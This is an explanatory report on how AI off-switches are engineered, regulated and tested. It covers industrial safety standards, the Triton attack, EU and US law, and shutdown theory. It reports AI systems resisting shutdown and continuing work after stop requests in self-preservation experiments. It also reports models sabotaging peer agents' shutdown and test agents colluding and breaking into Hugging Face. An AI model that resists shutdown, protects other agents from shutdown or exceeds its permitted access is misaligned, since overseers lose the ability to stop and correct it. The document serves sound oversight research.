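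IEC's drafters probably had hackers and disgruntled employees in mind, but "malevolent or unauthorised action" is broad enough to cover an AI system that acts against its operator. A developer could still argue that such action isn't reasonably foreseeable, but that has been hard to argue since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in the summer of 2026. A developer who accepts that it is foreseeable has so far accepted only a duty to list it as a hazard.

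### A firmer duty in process plants

IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. Its 2016 edition requires ("shall") security measures that the general standard only recommends ("should"). Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. The assessment must describe the threats, including intentional attacks on hardware and software; the likelihood and consequences of an attack; and the measures against it. Clause 11.2.12 then requires a design with "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks".

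Other clauses deal with the ways in which a technician, or somebody posing as one, could disable the protection:

- The functions for bypassing the safety system, testing it or changing its program need access protection.
- Staff may switch write access on or off only through a documented configuration process.
- Nobody may force an input or output to a chosen value while the system is in service unless procedures and access controls cover it, and any such forcing must be announced or set off an alarm.

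An example in the guidance volume goes further. The safety equipment is in separate cabinets, uses different technology from the ordinary controls, and has no connection to the internet or a phone line.

This is a real obligation, but it covers only the risks that the assessment identifies. If the people who assess an AI off-switch consider hackers and insiders but not the AI system itself, the design can conform without any resilience against that system. The obligation may also fall on the plant's owner instead of the supplier, because the owner usually holds the information needed for the assessment, as a note to clause 8.2.4 explains. With AI, the firm that trains a model and the firm that runs it as an agent may each have only part of that information.

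An engineer can show that a shutdown valve's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below one in 1,000, but neither standard sets a comparable target for the fraction of attacks on the valve that may succeed.

### How safety and security engineers divide the work

In 2019, IEC published a guide to this division, IEC TR 63069, a technical report that gives advice but sets no requirements. Safety engineers analyse hazards and specify safety functions under IEC 61508, while security engineers assess threats under IEC 62443 and put countermeasures around the safety equipment. The guide defines the security environment as the area in which all relevant countermeasures are in place and effective. Safety engineers may assume those countermeasures work when they evaluate their safety functions.

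Safety equipment should also not weaken the countermeasures, and the countermeasures should not interfere with a safety function. For example, a password prompt on an emergency stop would create a conflict that the two groups would have to resolve together.

It makes sense to split the work this way because a hazard analysis of a pressure vessel may stay valid for years, while a newly published software flaw can change the threat overnight, and few engineers are expert in both fields. But the split makes every safety integrity level depend on the assumption that attacks never succeed. In the formula from the previous section, P(stop fails) ≈ PFD + *a*·*q*, the safety engineer calculates the PFD and takes *q*, the chance that an attack succeeds, to be zero. The security engineer tries to keep *q* low but doesn't usually express it as a probability, and nobody is responsible for adding the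 two terms.

The idea of a security environment also fits outside attackers better than AI systems. A chemical plant can put its safety controller behind a boundary that keeps strangers out. An AI off-switch has to monitor the system's activity and act on the machines that run it, so the possible adversary is connected to the off-switch by design, and countermeasures at the outer boundary don't address that connection.

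### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that the clauses in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are not enough. He starts from three things an intruder can do to a plant: create a hazard, for instance by letting too much reactant into a reactor; make a known hazard more frequent than the safety analysis assumed; and disable the safety function, by blocking its sensors or altering its program so that it takes only some of the necessary actions.

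Ladkin then compares the clauses with weaknesses at nuclear power plants that Chatham House, a British policy institute, reported in 2015. Operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room. In 1992, malware from a contractor's infected computer entered a control system through a secure remote connection, and the connection's careful design helped it get in. Other plants had undocumented internet connections, unchanged factory-set passwords, or links between control systems and less protected business systems. He concludes that the two standards are not enough to eliminate any of these weaknesses.

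Ladkin leaves the clause-by-clause proof to the reader "as an exercise", and his conclusion is a little too sweeping. A plant that took the access clauses of IEC 61511 seriously would surely change its default passwords. But a plant could also conform after a superficial assessment that missed them, and he is right that the standard gives no guidance on who should have access. His example is the plant's security guards, who patrol in pairs so that each can watch the other. Even so, one guard may not see what the other is typing at a keyboard. Ladkin prefers the UK Health and Safety Executive's 2017 guidance, which deals in detail with particular devices and their weaknesses.

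### Triton

In 2017 intruders attacked the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They targeted its Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, which are designed to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The security company FireEye, which responded to the incident, described the malware that December and named it Triton.

The intruders moved through the plant's network to the Windows computer that engineers used to program the controllers. There they ran software that imitated Schneider's programming protocol and wrote their code into the controllers' memory. A Triconex controller has a physical key switch that is meant to block program changes in normal operation, but somebody had left it in the "program" position. Once in place, the code would have let the intruders read and change the controller's memory and run further commands, even after somebody turned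 the key back.

Each controller contains three main processors that run the same program and compare results, so that one faulty processor can't cause or prevent a shutdown by itself. During the attack, the code on some controllers' redundant processors failed a validation check. Those controllers went to their safe state and shut down the process, and the investigation that followed uncovered the malware. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, later said that the attack had also caused a shutdown in June, which the plant and its supplier had mistaken for a random equipment fault.

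The Triton attack proves that attackers will target the protective layer, which many engineers had thought too obscure or too well separated to be attacked. It also shows that a safety integrity level (SIL) is a poor measure of resistance to attack. Triconex controllers are certified for use up to SIL 3, but the intruders got in through a workstation and a key switch that no calculation of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 already allowed write access only through a controlled process, so following the standard more closely would have made the attack harder.

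The Triton case is weaker evidence that redundancy protects against intruders. The processors compared their code to detect hardware faults, and the check appears to have caught a mistake in the attackers' software. If all three processors had carried the same malicious code, the check would have passed. Triton also became public because it failed, and nobody can count similar attacks that went unnoticed. The plant had no emergency while its protection was disabled. US prosecutors alleged in an indictment unsealed in 2022 that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often such an attack succeeds.

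### Machines and malicious third parties

IEC 61508 requires designers only to consider deliberate attack, but European machinery law will soon give manufacturers a legal duty to resist it. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive, applies from 20 January 2027. Under Annex III, control systems must withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data against deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in them.

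The term "third parties" excludes the machine's own software. The same annex requires that machinery whose behaviour evolves as it learns must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people can correct it at all times. This rule covers a robot that drifts into unsafe habits and, read literally, would also cover one that resists correction, but its drafters wrote it as a rule about control, not as a defence against an opponent. Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but an outside body must take part in assessing safety components that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function.

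### Seven binding rules out of forty

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything:

- the EU AI Act
- California's AI Transparency Act
- China's 2023 measures on generative AI
- China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI
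- Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization
- Korea's Framework Act on AI
- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence

The count of forty is somewhat inflated because it includes thirteen similar American statutes on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would make the figure seven out of 28.

Most of the seven don't deal with an off-switch in the sense of a chain that halts a running system. China's measures let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control illegal content. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Perez finds only three instruments that target a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's AI law. In Korea, the head of any central government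 agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but no dedicated institution supports that power. Vietnam's law divides the work most completely, requiring developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and letting state agencies require suspension themselves.

Lawmakers know that a model may work against its developer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report cases in which a frontier model uses deception to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Neither statute gives anyone authority to interrupt the model during or after such an incident.

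Perez examined policy frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft and found none that commits the company to build a means of interruption. Google DeepMind's framework includes in the remaining risk the chance that somebody or something circumvents, deactivates or subverts its safeguards. If that risk is unacceptable, the stated response is to withhold deployment. The framework has no provision for a model that is already running.

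### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a halt in a safe state, which the Act doesn't define. Systems are classed as high-risk mostly by their use, such as in recruitment or critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

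The article does not require the button to work against a system that resists. The closest wording is in recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, which refers to built-in constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". A court may use a recital to interpret an article, but a recital creates no duty of its own. The Act's binding text on attacks, like the Machinery Regulation's, concerns outsiders. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

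For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance. It must include an assessment of the oversight measures in its technical documentation and explain the measures in the instructions for use. According to Perez, no public authority may press the stop button, and the Act does not require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

General-purpose models fall under other provisions. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, but this does not necessarily halt every copy. The voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to addressing a system that resists control. It lists loss of control, including the loss of the ability to shut a model down, as a risk to manage, and includes deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes. However, the provider itself decides whether the risk is acceptable.

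### The American bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

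In announcing the bill, Lieu warned that powerful AI systems may "even resist human intervention", according to MLex's *US Reps. Lieu, Moran introduce AI 'kill switch' bill* (2026). The bill's definition of a "covered incident" includes sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and cases where an AI system hides its capabilities, intentions or actions from a shutdown mechanism. A company would have 15 days to report such an incident, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could respond with an emergency order.

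But although the bill covers systems that resist shutdown, it does not require the shutdown to work against them. If an AI system sabotages a shutdown instruction, the Secretary can order the company to shut the system down, and the company will have to use the capability the system has just sabotaged or find another. A company could arguably comply by maintaining a switch that works only on cooperative systems. The Secretary could require more in the detailed rules, but the published standards on how to shut a system down would be voluntary.

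The bill does not require anyone outside the company to find out whether the shutdown works until after an emergency order. Before then, the Secretary may investigate but has no duty to test the switch. After an order, the company must confirm that it has carried it out, and the government must then check by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. No law in Perez's survey provides for this much verification.

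Under the bill, a technical defect that puts a company in breach doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to look for defects and repair them, which is sensible for ordinary faults, but it is riskier when the AI system may be an adversary. Nothing in the bill requires the model to stay off during those 30 days, so a system that knew the switch was broken would have a month to act. After the 30 days, penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

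The bill also may not cover incidents that begin as tests. It covers incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began as an internal test of OpenAI's models. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, while a company could argue that they were still in a structured test.

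### California's independent verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 gives more weight to verification than either the AI Act or the federal bill. It directed state agencies to consult experts and recommend changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026). The order did not itself require companies to install one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a shutdown requirement.

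The resulting report, published on 16 November, recommends that developers of large AI systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also gain the power to order an immediate halt. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need strong evidence that a model is about to cause a catastrophe or could well escape human control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

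Requiring a company to demonstrate a shutdown is better than requiring it only to have the ability, because a demonstration produces evidence before an emergency. The strength of that evidence depends on the test. If a company halts a well-behaved model at an agreed time while an auditor watches, the auditor learns that the commands arrive and the servers stop. This is close to a proof test, and it would find an expired password or a data centre that had been left out. It would show almost nothing about whether the shutdown would work on a model that tries to copy itself, mislead the monitor or keep a job running under another account. None of the tasks in the September order, as Random Lengths News lists them, requires the verifier to test against such a model.

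The verifiers also need to be independent in practice. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters reports that the panel therefore suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. The state agency in charge has until 1 May 2027 to publish application criteria for verification organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

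Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* describes the shutdown power as meant for cases where a developer cannot or will not contain a dangerous system. A legally binding order can compel an unwilling developer, but if the developer has tried and failed to contain the system, the order helps only if someone else, such as the data centre's operator, can carry it out.

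| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must the stop withstand outsiders? | Must it withstand the AI system? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, if the attempt is reasonably foreseeable | Not expressly, but people must always be able to correct self-evolving machines | Usually the manufacturer; an outside body for some machine-learning safety components |
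| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Through Article 15, which covers the whole system | Only in a recital | Usually the provider |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the House | Not stated | Not stated; sabotage counts as an incident | The government, after an emergency order |
| California's executive order | Recommendations delivered, no law yet | Not stated | Not stated | An independent organisation, continuously |

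### Six places to stop an agent

These rules mostly assume that somebody can stop an AI system at a single point. Perez identifies six points where people can interrupt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies often control these points. If the model's provider stops answering requests, the agent's program may carry on with instructions it has already received. If the operator shuts down the program's server, somebody or something can start the program again elsewhere. No instrument in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none provides for stopping a system at several points at once.

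The AI Act can move the duty to make a high-risk system stoppable away from the company best able to act. A firm that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the legal provider and takes on that duty. The company that trained the model, and may still be running it, then owes the new provider only information and reasonable technical access. An AI system that resists being stopped would benefit from the resulting confusion over responsibility, even if it did nothing to cause it.

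Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models from different laboratories coded independently. No stop occurred in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal authority (506 cases) rather than technology (126 cases). This supports the lawmakers' emphasis on powers and duties, although the result depends heavily on Perez's choice to classify deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap.

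The proportions reverse for agentic systems. Of 35 such cases, 30 lacked the technical means to stop the system and only 5 lacked the authority. In those 30 cases, an official with the power to order a halt would still have needed a mechanism that nobody had built. The sample is small, and the coding of autonomy was the least reliable part of the study. Most of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents.

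## Do AI systems act against their own off-switches?

Few of the rules on stopping AI require the stop to work when the system itself resists it. How much this matters depends on *a* in the earlier formula, the chance that someone or something is trying to defeat the stop when it is needed. Theorists have argued since at least 2008 that a capable AI system could have reason to resist. In recent experiments, some models resisted in most runs under one set of instructions and in none under another.

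### A reason to keep running

An AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being stopped if it would get further by running longer, even if it has no survival instinct. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". The same applies to booking flights, proving theorems or making money, so researchers expect systems with very different goals to have this reason to stay on.

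Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds a gap in this argument. An AI system may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. Staying on would help with some of its goals and damage others, so predicting what it will do requires knowing what the goals are and how much each one counts. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown while causing an existential catastrophe, which is far more than the designer of an off-switch needs to worry about, but the argument has the same gap when applied to smaller emergencies.

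### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives a more exact version. He imagines an agent with a shutdown button that people may press. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He describes the agent as wanting things, but his results require only that it act as if it did.

The First Theorem assumes that the agent:

- ranks any two prospects the same way whatever else is on offer
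- thinks at least one step ahead
- doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows
- treats equally good prospects as interchangeable within a gamble
- has transitive preferences, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C
- prefers a higher chance of the better outcome

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers shutting down, it will reliably try to cause a press, a tendency some researchers want to build in deliberately. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0, and expects a 50% chance of a press if it leaves the button alone and a 10% chance if it interferes. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 5, and interfering has an expected value of 9. Interfering would still have the higher expected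 value if staying on were only slightly better than shutting down, because tampering carries no penalty in this setting.

An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would have no reason to touch the button. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. It follows that if the agent is indifferent between two prospects and prefers a third to one of them, it also prefers the third to the other.

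Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can run for a short or a long time and find zero to five facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. That makes 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent were indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it would have to prefer a long run with three to that short run. So it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run length to the other, so it may have a reason to interfere with the button.

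In practice, tampering takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. The Third Theorem concerns agents that will accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as nearly any useful agent must. Suppose the fact-finder prefers finding four facts today and five tomorrow to finding five today and two tomorrow. Suppose it also prefers finding five today and two tomorrow to finding five today and then shutting down. By transitivity, it prefers four today and five tomorrow to five today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. A more patient agent will give up more facts today to prevent the shutdown.

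These results are conditional, and nobody has shown that today's language models meet the conditions. The third condition of the First Theorem is the easiest to doubt. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop once somebody asks. The request also gives the agent information, because people who want to stop it probably have a reason. Thornley accepts that developers could try to train agents to dislike tampering, but he doubts that they could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough, because they can't predict their systems' behavior well.

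An agent can only be relied on to leave the button alone if it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions, so one remedy might be to design agents that do. Thornley proposes dropping completeness. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid-based games to be neutral between shorter and longer runs. The training succeeded, but Thorstad objects that such an agent, offered a two-step game or a five-step game with more coins, chooses the length at random, however many coins the longer game contains.

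### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

An agent's own aims can also give it a reason to defer to a person. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the off-switch game, which *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) restates and extends. In the original game, the agent can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person either allows the action or switches the agent off. The agent and the person gain or lose the same amount from the action, but the agent doesn't know how much.

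Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because they block the action when it is harmful. With such a person in charge, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is better whenever the agent sees both a chance of benefit and a chance of harm.

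Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, and the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten. Acting is now worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so the agent goes ahead. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

where β measures how erratic the person is. Halving the agent's uncertainty cuts this range to a quarter. An agent that learns more about its work therefore has less reason to defer, unless its overseer becomes more reliable too.

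The game also assumes that the agent aims to satisfy the person's preferences and is only unsure what they are. A system with aims of its own would not have this reason to wait.

### Agents that would each wait alone

Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that would each defer when acting alone still defer when there are several of them. In their main example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking the manager, ask first, or cancel it. Each expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to do badly. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so each agent expects the other's campaign to lower the overall result.

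If the second agent has scrapped its campaign, the first expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. The same is true with the roles reversed. If both ask, the first expects 0.39 and the second 0.40. But the first can raise its figure to 0.41 by launching, which removes the risk that the manager runs only the other campaign. Once the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. The first then expects −0.10, but going back to asking would give it −0.18. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, and both expect less than if they had both asked.

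When the value of two actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values, agents that each defer alone also defer as a group, however many there are. A small departure from that sum can be enough to make them act. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent whose action has an expected value of 0.4 defers. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the figure compared with the limit rises to 0.55, and the agent acts when it expects the other to act.

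The agents in this model choose at the same time and can't communicate. Real agents often can communicate, which might make them more or less likely to accept a stop. Even so, a developer who has tested each agent separately can't infer that a team of them will accept one.

### Interrupted maths problems

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the largest experiment on shutdown resistance, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. As Thorstad describes the set-up, a model had to solve a series of maths problems, fetching each with a command. Partway through, it received a warning that the next such command would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

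Without any instruction to accept the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. All three are 2025 models. Instructions then made a great difference:

| Instruction in the user's message | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

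Regardless of wording, models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sets before the user's first message. This surprised Schlatter and colleagues, and it is a problem for developers who planned to put a shutdown rule there. When models were explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown, the highest rate of interference recorded for any model was 97%.

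Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what to do. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting when the researchers told them that complying meant continuing to ask for the next task. They also stopped when the researchers explained that a more capable system was about to replace the model.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, repeated part of the experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. With an instruction in the system prompt to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%), compared with the 23.4% of 1,000 runs that Schlatter and colleagues had reported. With wording based on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of another 100 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The participant tested only one model with one kind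 of task.

Thorstad reads the results as a problem with Grok 4 more than with AI models in general. That is a little generous to the other models, since o4-mini also resisted in nearly a quarter of the original trials despite its developer's instructions not to. But he is right that a single sentence from the user was enough to stop GPT-5 from resisting and almost enough to stop o3.

### Newer models

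*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven later models in October 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, inserted a stop request at a random point, and recorded how the model under test responded. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a production emergency or a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. With 50 tasks from each source, six kinds of request and ten positions, there were 63,000 tests across the seven models.

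In the main tests, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without this check on the two benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of requests each model failed to obey.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check |
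|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 0 |

With the signature check, four of the seven models failed to stop at most 1.1% of the time in every test. Without it, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the stop requests on Terminal-Bench. Some of this may be reasonable caution, since the agent couldn't tell who was asking. But doubt about the sender can't explain all the failures, because about 61% of failures to stop on SWE-chat came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine.

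In 77% of the failures without the check, the model kept working without refusing the request. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these. The wording of the request mattered again. Qwen disobeyed 18.2% of plain "stop now" requests on SWE-chat, about three times its average there.

These percentages aren't comparable with those of Schlatter and colleagues, who measured whether a model got past a shutdown mechanism, because Biyani and colleagues measured whether it agreed to stop when asked. Their low figures are encouraging about *a*, but they don't measure *q*, the chance that an attempt to defeat the stop succeeds. A switch that cuts the power doesn't need the model's agreement, but one that only asked Qwen to stop would fail on about one Terminal-Bench request in nine.

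Biyani and colleagues point out that a model which manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, and a model might defend one acquired in training more strongly. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, easily identified the benchmark recordings as tests but found the SWE-chat recordings about as test-like as real use. Disobedience was no more common on SWE-chat than on Terminal-Bench, which is mildly reassuring. Developers have released stronger models since these tests.

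### Protecting another agent

Some of the highest recent rates of shutdown interference come from experiments in which the shutdown threatens a different agent. Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published one such study, *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, on 23 September 2026. Financial Express reports that the 17 models tested, which it doesn't name, interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

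The researchers gave the agents no task to finish. They only asked them to explore their surroundings, as etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) explains, so that a wish to complete some job couldn't account for the result. Several conditions changed the rate:

- Interference was more common when the shutdown looked harder to reverse and when more agents took part.
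- An explicit ban reduced it without ending it.
- It was less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the others.
- Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably.
- An unrelated task nearly eliminated it, but the rate rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

Earlier studies found similar behaviour. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had given seven models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to protect the other model. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment on four models, mostly from older generations. Adding a peer to the scenario raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Other models refused on principle or complied fully.

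METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a security test in July 2026 and took part together in the break-in at Hugging Face ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", August 2026). The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so the case is evidence that agents can cooperate without permission, but not that they resist shutdown. METR has also documented agents that gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026).

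This matters for off-switches because, as Fortune notes, companies increasingly use one AI agent to supervise another. If the supervisor tends to protect the agent it watches, the noticing and deciding steps may fail exactly when that agent needs to be stopped. The assumption of separate channels would then fail too.

### Four explanations

**Task completion.** Developers train models to finish tasks, and a model may treat a shutdown as an obstacle. This fits the maths experiment, in which o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown in most trials when they had unfinished problems and no instruction to allow it, but hardly ever once the user told them to allow it. It also fits some of the reasons models gave in the study by Biyani and colleagues. Asked to stop because the budget was nearly gone, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, about a quarter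 of the non-compliant responses put the task first. However, a model's stated reasons don't establish what caused its behaviour, and on SWE-bench more than half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The 17-model study is harder to explain this way because its agents had nothing to finish.

Some models may have resisted shutdown because they misread their instructions. A model told both to solve every problem and to allow a shutdown has to guess which instruction takes priority. The DeepMind results and the o4-mini replication strongly support this explanation for the maths experiment. It works less well for Grok 4, which resisted in 67% of trials after the user had plainly resolved the conflict. It also can't easily explain why some models confirmed that a stop request was genuine and kept working.

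**Role-play.** Language models learn from a lot of fiction, including stories about machines that refuse to die, and a dramatic scenario may prompt them to continue the story. The agents in the 17-model study used emotional language and spoke of murder, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026). They interfered more when the shutdown was more final and less when it seemed routine, which fits this explanation, but real concern for the other agent would produce much the same pattern.

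**Self-preservation.** A model might value its own continued operation, either for its own sake or as a means to other goals, as the theory predicts. Models protect themselves more when a peer is present, which is consistent with this explanation but also with others. The best evidence against it is DeepMind's finding that models stopped resisting after learning that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more.

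*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, finds weak positive evidence in both of the self-preservation studies it examines. One of them, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models into an acute crisis in which a harmful act was the only way to protect their goal. Some models reasoned about the organisation's interests instead of their own. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers. It adds that neither study looked for slower strategies, such as hiding capabilities or gathering resources.

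The four explanations can all be true at once. The most plausible reading is that most of the resistance in single-agent tests comes from misread instructions and a trained habit of finishing tasks, and that agents protect each other for some other reason, perhaps role-play. The evidence that these systems have a settled drive for self-preservation is weak.

### Designing without knowing the cause

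The cause matters a great deal to a developer who wants to train the behaviour away. If models misread instructions, clearer ones will help, while a model with a drive to survive might only learn to hide it. But the engineer who builds the off-switch has to handle the behaviour whatever its cause. If an agent keeps running after a stop command, the harm continues whether the agent was confused, diligent, play-acting or determined to survive. For this purpose, *a* should count any behaviour that works against the stop, intended or not.

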